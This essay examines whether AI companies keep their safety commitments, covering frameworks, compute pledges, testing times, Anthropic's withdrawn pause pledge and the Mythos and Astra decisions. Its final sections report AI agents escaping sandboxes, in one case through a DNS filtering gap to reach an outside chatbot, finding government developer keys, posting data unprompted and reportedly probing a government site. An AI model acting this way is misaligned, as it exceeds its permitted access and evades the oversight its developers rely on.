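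One indicator was whether a company limits access to its model weights to people whose jobs require it. To earn the point, a company had to say this about the weights in particular. Rules about access to code or data didn't count. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic didn't, because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't say they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic is unlikely to let every employee copy its most valuable asset, so it probably scored zero because it hadn't written the restriction down.

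A zero can therefore mean that a company disclosed nothing, not that it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. The low average for weight security also depends on how Palantir is scored. Palantir is a software company that, as far as the researchers could tell, builds no frontier models. The 17% average counts it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the study's detailed tables give it full marks by default, which raises the average to 23%.

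At least one zero does reflect a real gap in testing. The White House text lists the dangers that companies should test for, including a model's ability to copy itself. Meta scored zero on whether it tested for everything on the list. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a spokesperson confirmed that Meta didn't specifically test for self-copying, though it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks unaided.

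The scores can also be too generous. The average for watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made images and sound, was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got full marks automatically. Among the eight companies that make either, the average was 84%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents child abuse from being detected.

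OpenAI's score for rewarding people who report faults may also be generous. The researchers gave it full marks for widening its reward scheme to cover problems with its models. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer in 2024 that the scheme excluded such problems. The researchers relied on an OpenAI page from 2023, so one of these judgements is probably wrong. Careful readers can disagree even about a scheme that OpenAI describes in public, so a difference of a few points between companies is weak evidence that one has kept its promises better than another.

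### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, is easier to check. That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) published theirs in the first ten days of the month, which suggests the deadline had some effect.

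xAI met it only with a draft, which applied to future models that it wasn't yet developing. The company promised a revised version within three months and took six.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the eight signatories without a framework as having failed to honour their commitment. METR lists them: IBM and Samsung, which had published related documents, and Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires it to give a framework to EU officials. It may therefore have one that the public can't read, but that wouldn't fulfil its promise at Seoul to publish one.

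A company can also publish a framework that leaves out some of what it agreed to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which hadn't.

At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, rates these thresholds among the weakest areas. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many wrote that a risk must not be "severe", or must be "acceptable", without saying how to measure it. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

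Low marks are unsurprising, because older industries took decades to develop the standards that SaferAI applied. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks, 20 points more than Anthropic, the top scorer. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

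It's harder to know whether the companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as mostly in operation and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answers to a questionnaire.

### The AI Safety Index

The same institute's index for summer 2026 is the broadest recent assessment. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, and the overall grade is the average. These are the overall results and three of the six areas:

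| Company | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| SpaceXAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
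| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including plans to keep them under control. The reviewers thought no company had a credible plan. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause.

Some of their criticisms concern everyday practice. No company had run a controlled trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm. Almost none had got a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the company told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to any outside body.

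The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it isn't a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At least two of the 37 indicators don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. One is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's own questionnaire.

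These two indicators probably matter little, since the outside experts decide how much weight each one gets. But because the experts have that freedom and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, readers can't work out exactly why a company got a C and not a D.

The index measures how safely a company behaves by the reviewers' standards, not whether it has kept its promises. DeepSeek's F doesn't show that it broke the Seoul commitments, because it never signed them. Anthropic got the highest grade for its framework, a B−, even though it had retreated from the pause pledge and one reviewer thought this had undermined every company's framework.

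### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. It promised that, over four years, the work would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Few safety promises have included a number, and this one was for compute, which every team in the company wanted.

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to that share. Its computing power came out of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after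 making the promise, and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. When American senators asked that summer whether it would honour the pledge, the company replied that it had committed the computing power "to AI safety over a multi-year period". That purpose is broader than the original one, and almost any safety work could count towards it.

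OpenAI technically has until July 2027, when the four years end, to keep its promise. The team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the end. Under the last reading, the company could have given the team very little for three years and still kept its word.

The pledge has also become much easier to keep. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply has quadrupled every year since then, a fifth of the 2023 amount is now about 0.3% of the total. OpenAI could devote that much to safety research and publish the figures to prove it. But the researchers who needed the chips in 2023 have lost those years, and most of the promise's value depended on starting the work early.

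### Safety reports that came late

Google had promised the White House that it would report on the safety of significant new models. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the world, and soon made it free to use. The first safety report on the model appeared on April 16. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available.

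The White House text sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept its promise. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and by April 16 the public had been using this one for three weeks. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can choose when its duty to report begins.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same April without any safety report, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". This is a stronger defence than Google's, because the White House commitments cover only models more powerful than the best existing ones, and OpenAI already had more capable models. OpenAI did what it had agreed to do, but the promise was probably too narrow.

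xAI took longer than either of them. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a report on August 20. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company on safety, had said in July that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but for six weeks nobody outside could see the results. xAI hadn't signed the White House commitments. It had agreed at Seoul to be open about how it handled severe risks, though again without a deadline for each model.

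Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report no later than the day they release a new frontier model, which was previously only a vague promise.

### How long should testing take?

All the leading companies promised to test their models before release, but none promised a minimum testing time. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week in May 2024, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Transformer. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

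The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to test new models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient.

Both sides may be right. A computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight, and repeating them for another month would add little. But automated tests find the problems their designers thought of. People can find others if they have weeks to explore a model, which a short deadline prevents. OpenAI's promise set no minimum testing period, so the company could cut testing from months to days without breaking it.

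The White House promise covers public releases, so it doesn't prevent companies from using a model widely themselves before outside testing is finished. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the nine companies in its index, had disclosed how outside testing relates to internal use. OpenAI said that the outside tests had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Its staff may therefore have been using a dangerous model before they had the full test results.

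### Do companies keep the cheap promises?

You might expect companies to keep a promise more often when keeping it is cheap and everyone can see the result. The White House scores fit that expectation:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Describe the model's limitations | 12 |
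| Have outsiders attack the model to find faults | 8 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Test for every danger on the White House list | 2 |
| Share non-public information about risks with a government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1, not counting Palantir's default point |

However, Wang and colleagues used only public evidence, so their method would give hidden practices low scores even if every company were honest. We therefore can't conclude from those scores that companies neglect these practices.

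There is better evidence on whether companies keep easier promises more often, because some easy and hard promises are equally visible. Describing a model's abilities, describing its limitations and publishing safety evaluations all produce a public document. All sixteen companies described abilities, which also helps to sell the product. Twelve described limitations. Only five published safety evaluations, which require expensive tests and may reveal something embarrassing. Part of the drop arises because some of the sixteen make products, such as Adobe's image generator, that are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so they have less need for these evaluations. Nobody has measured how hard each promise is to keep, so these judgments of difficulty are informed guesses.

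There are also exceptions. None of the sixteen companies got the point for helping the public understand AI, although a large company could do that for little money. Publishing a framework is also inexpensive and easy for outsiders to see, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories didn't do it. Most of those eight are outside the small group of leading companies and attract less attention from journalists and regulators, so breaking the promise probably did them little harm.

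The late safety reports suggest that we should consider the cost of delaying a release as well as the cost of the promised task. Writing a report costs Google almost nothing, but holding back a finished model for three weeks until the report is ready could cost it a good deal if a rival releases something better in the meantime. A promise to publish before release can therefore cost more to keep than a promise to publish eventually.

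We know of only a few cases involving the most expensive promises. OpenAI's pledge of computing power is the clearest example of one that a company didn't visibly keep, and we know about the apparent failure because several insiders talked to a reporter. Journalists have little reason to write about a team that received the computers it was promised, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies fail. They also leave out any failures that nobody has reported.

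A kept promise may be weak evidence of a company's restraint, because the company might have done the same thing without promising. Several companies were already working on standards for labelling AI-made images before they promised the White House to do so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to warn one another about threats and dangerous abilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but not which members or what the information was about, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such sharing is useful if it happened, but companies would have good reason to do it even without a promise, because it protects each of them from attacks that the others have already seen.

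## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, before a pause had ever been required, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it. It could have become the most expensive safety promise in the industry. Some people thought withdrawing the promise was more honest than leaving it in place and probably breaking it later, but others had already made decisions that relied on the promise.

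### How the wording changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't follow its safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a certain ability needed the next level's safeguards. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. If Anthropic built such a model before these safeguards were ready, it had to wait until they were.

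The 2023 text had one exception, which was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. A rival company releasing a careless chatbot would almost certainly not have qualified.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but widened the exception. It still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But a new footnote said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protection. Anthropic would then try to persuade the American government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI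 policy research organisation GovAI, points out that an ordinary competitor could trigger this clause, so all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle from then on.

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment not to train or deploy. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. This promise is almost impossible to break because it only commits the company to considering a pause. Anthropic still listed Version 3.4 as current on December 2.

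### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Regardless of its rivals, Anthropic plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. If AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically, it also plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

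The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At that same point, every developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by hostile states. It will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

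Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, many with dates. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has to report whether it meets them. In February it set a goal of becoming better at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. It gave itself until January 1, 2027, and had only "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on October 6. Anthropic judged its own success, but outsiders could at least see the goal and its deadline. The October roadmap also includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

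Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Under this policy, the company could report that the AI industry is imposing a high risk on the world and still decide to go on selling its models, partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve that report.

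Appendix A lists the cases in which Anthropic would still delay:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- Every rival at that level can already make such an argument. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

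If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither case covers a situation in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one of them is careless. That is roughly how the industry looks today, and it is when a pause would be hardest to keep. In the first case, the delay also lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead, so if its nearest rival is four months behind, Anthropic has promised a delay of about four months at most. The leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model faces the same limit.

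### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing on its own could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

The race models support this argument when companies are evenly matched. But Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise in advance because it thought the conflict was likely.

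The company had also hoped in 2023 that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 why that failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution despite the uncertainty, but the evidence was too weak to convince anyone else, and Washington had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

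Anthropic might also have been unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. RAND describes its top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable intelligence agencies, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the levels.

Its remaining argument, which Holden Karnofsky has also made, is that when crossing a threshold would be burdensome, a company has a reason to decide that its models haven't crossed it. Anthropic faced such a decision two weeks before it changed the policy. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It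 admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how thin the evidence had become. Claude had reached the top score on most tests of independent work, so they no longer revealed much, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees may well have been right, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. But a survey of one's own staff is a poor basis for a decision with so much money at stake. Version 3.0 then dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one. That removed the temptation to fudge the answer, but it also removed the expensive duty that came with crossing the threshold.

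All of these arguments would also suit a company that wanted to keep selling, so we can't tell from them how much commercial pressure mattered. They are still good arguments, because a company with no interest in profit would have had the same trouble with ambiguous tests and with spies it couldn't keep out.

### Was the promise ever binding?

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often argue. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily think the company was making commitments it couldn't back out of later.

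Some Anthropic staff had encouraged that impression. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published an essay on the same forum titled "RSPs Are Pauses Done Right". He argued that a pause with clear conditions for starting and ending would win support more easily than an open-ended one. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic made its commitment look more binding than it was and failed to correct the mistake.

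The footnote is a weaker defence than it looks. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic never announced that a rival had done so. Instead, it rewrote the policy, which it could have done without the footnote.

Anthropic had probably also benefited from the stronger reading, since its reputation for responsible practices attracts staff. By the time Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, anyone who had joined because of it had already turned down other jobs and could not get back the years they had worked there. A company that knows people rely on a generous reading of its words, and benefits from that, has some duty to correct them.

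Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but they became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the footnote, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information in its place, which they prefer. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the public was losing less than it seemed.

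Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest retraction is better than a promise the company would quietly evade. A government that expects a company to stop by itself may put off writing rules, so it should know if no pause is coming. But Anthropic had other options. It could have promised to announce any weakening of the policy six months before it took effect, so that employees, customers and legislators had time to respond. Williams and Freund also suggest some modest promises it could have added, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models.

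They also argued in March that if the problem is that nobody can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation. That criticism has lost some force since November, when Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. In the same essay he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This is a kind of commitment to pause, but it depends only on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe.

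Withdrawing the promise did the business no visible harm. Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and presumably few customers had bought Claude because of the promise. The loss of goodwill may have lasted longer. In late November, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that criticism was mounting from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, although by then the critics had other complaints as well. Mowshowitz (2026), who is still a critic, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standards, which Amodei hopes rivals will race to match, are "woefully inadequate".

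### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

The new policy soon faced a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which is the one Anthropic meant, is that AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, plausibly because AI is doing the research. At that pace, two years of progress would happen in one. If the computing power and efficiency behind new models normally grow ninefold in a year, they would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

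Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. In an August report, it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

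Here Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had crossed a threshold, when it could have waited for firmer data. That fits the claim that a company will be franker about crossing thresholds when doing so requires less of it. The drawback is that crossing the threshold now obliges Anthropic to do much less. At the nearest equivalent level in the old policy, Anthropic expected to need protection against hostile states, and to pause if it didn't have it. The new policy requires it to pursue the goals in its roadmap, report on them and accept an outside review.

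The first case in Appendix A could also apply because of the declaration, but only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close behind. It is unlikely to have that evidence, because the leading companies' released models are so evenly matched. Anthropic did delay the general release of new models at the end of November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

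### What happens when every promise depends on the others?

Other developers have competitor clauses too. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival builds or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that relaxing won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause stricter than the footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which didn't require Anthropic to remain more protective than the rival.

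Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a looser clause. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google thus made much the same move a year before Anthropic did. It drew much less criticism, perhaps because nobody had thought its commitments were binding. In its framework of the same month, Meta made the comparison with rivals part of the risk threshold. It rated a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so the existence of an equally dangerous rival model could bring Meta's below the threshold.

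Suppose five companies each promise to keep a safeguard as long as the other four do. They can all keep it indefinitely or all drop it, and either way every company is honouring its promise. Mistakes tend to push them towards dropping it. Suppose each company has a 5% chance each year (an invented figure) of wrongly concluding that a particular rival has cheated. The five companies make 20 such judgements a year, and the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So at least one company will probably relax its safeguards by mistake within a year, giving the others a real reason to do the same.

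The starting point also matters. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. For its most demanding safeguards, it now starts lower and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach, they could all stay at the lower level, each willing to raise its safeguards only once it had strong evidence that all the others were doing the same. Under the old approach, one company had to lower its safeguards first, and it would have taken the blame.

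The case for a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards because rivals have relaxed theirs, is much stronger for filters than for keeping control of the company's own models. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model refuses least, so strict filters at one company achieve little if an equally capable model elsewhere has none. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a model that might sabotage its own developer any safer, and two such models are more dangerous than one.

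Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Earlier events give this worry some support. Anthropic widened its competitor clause six months before OpenAI wrote one, although OpenAI could easily have thought of it independently.

### Which promises are weaker now?

| Promise | Before February 2026 | Now | Effect |
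|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Yes, unless rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | Only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals are safe | Much weaker |
| Protect model weights from hostile states | Required at a future level | Recommended to the industry | Weaker |
| Make a written case that automated research is safe | Required once a model could replace a junior researcher | Recommended, at a higher threshold | Weaker |
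| Keep ASL-3 protections | Required, unless rivals lacked equivalents | Required whatever rivals do | Firmer |
| Explain the overall risk | Mostly reports on individual models | Regular reports, including some internal models | Easier to check |
| Improve safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined at higher levels | Specific public goals, not binding | Easier to check |

The four questions from the start lead to a similar conclusion. The new promises are more precise than the old ones about documents and dates but less precise about safety itself, since a "strong argument" can mean almost anything and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outsiders can see more than before, though employees can see slightly less. Anthropic previously showed the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has only had to show it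 to at least 200 people.

Breaking a safety promise still mainly hurts a company's reputation, and breaking Anthropic's new promises would hurt its reputation less. Releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have been a scandal, whereas Anthropic says missing a roadmap goal would only "reflect poorly" on it. The company also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy might not break any law. And Anthropic can still change the policy on its own, including the promise to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

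## Have companies accepted real costs for safety?

In 2026, the year Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up money or time and said it was for safety. A sacrifice is a costly signal only if the company really lost something and had no other good reason to make it. For instance, a developer short of computers loses little by holding back a model it couldn't have offered to many customers anyway.

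### Refusing the Pentagon

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By February 2026, the two were openly disputing Anthropic's limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that OpenAI announced its own deal to provide the Pentagon with AI.

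The contract was worth at most about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had just passed $19 billion after growing 36% in two weeks. The label was more dangerous because the Pentagon can use it to keep a supplier's products out of defence work, and Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power, both sell to the military. There was no visible damage to Anthropic's revenue, which more than doubled in the next quarter, but its leaders couldn't have known that in February.

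Outsiders can be surer of this sacrifice than of any other that year, because the Pentagon announced the penalty itself and did not want to make Anthropic look good. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that the military was already using Claude to help identify and rank targets in Iran, as part of a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, so Anthropic was not withholding an unfinished product. Anthropic may have hoped to impress its staff and customers, but there are less damaging ways to do that than a public fight with the government.

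The Iran report also shows that Anthropic was willing to sell AI for war and refused only particular uses.

OpenAI's deal gave the Pentagon another supplier almost immediately, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit what the military could do with AI. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". He is hardly neutral, and outsiders can't tell how much the two companies' limits differ without reading the contracts.

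Anthropic resisted the Pentagon in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. It could keep building better models after turning away a customer, so the refusal did not set it back in the race, whereas a pause would have. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business to keep its limits on use, but much weaker evidence about whether it would hold back a model.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

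In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The public got a model of the same class about two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9.

Nobody has published a figure for what withholding Mythos, its strongest model, cost Anthropic. The growth rates in the company's November filing imply that its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though it withheld Mythos for most of that time. It might have earned more with Mythos on general sale, but perhaps not much more. Fortune reported in May that Anthropic was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope with demand. If it had no spare computers, it would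 have had to take capacity away from its existing products to sell Mythos.

The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. But that lead also made it less risky for Anthropic to hold the model back, because customers who wanted one like it couldn't easily get it from a rival. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also helps advertise the version that eventually goes on sale.

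This makes the restriction weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute. A careless company that was short of computers and well ahead of its rivals could have done the same without giving up much. Still, a company that only wanted publicity had no need to help other organisations repair their software, and the two months were useful to those organisations whatever Anthropic's motives were.

### OpenAI stops training

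OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. One of its unreleased models escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training and testing, and OpenAI halted development in July after disclosing a cyberattack on Hugging Face. On August 7 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was slowing work on it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by August 18 the company had paused its frontier training and was moving resources to safety.

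On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating.

As with Mythos, the developer held the model back, added safeguards and then sold it, but this time the developer, OpenAI, had promised to do so. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model is rated Critical, so the company made its own work harder by giving Astra that rating. Karnofsky had warned that companies would be tempted to decide that their models hadn't crossed such thresholds. OpenAI either resisted the temptation or thought the evidence was too plain to deny. The delay did it little lasting harm, since by Mowshowitz's account Astra was soon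 impressing users, to Anthropic's disadvantage.

OpenAI again paused training of its newest models on September 25, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. Five days earlier, an AI agent assigned to look up information had found a gap in its sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Besides pausing training, the company stopped evaluating the models and running them with tools. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one.

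The pause came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

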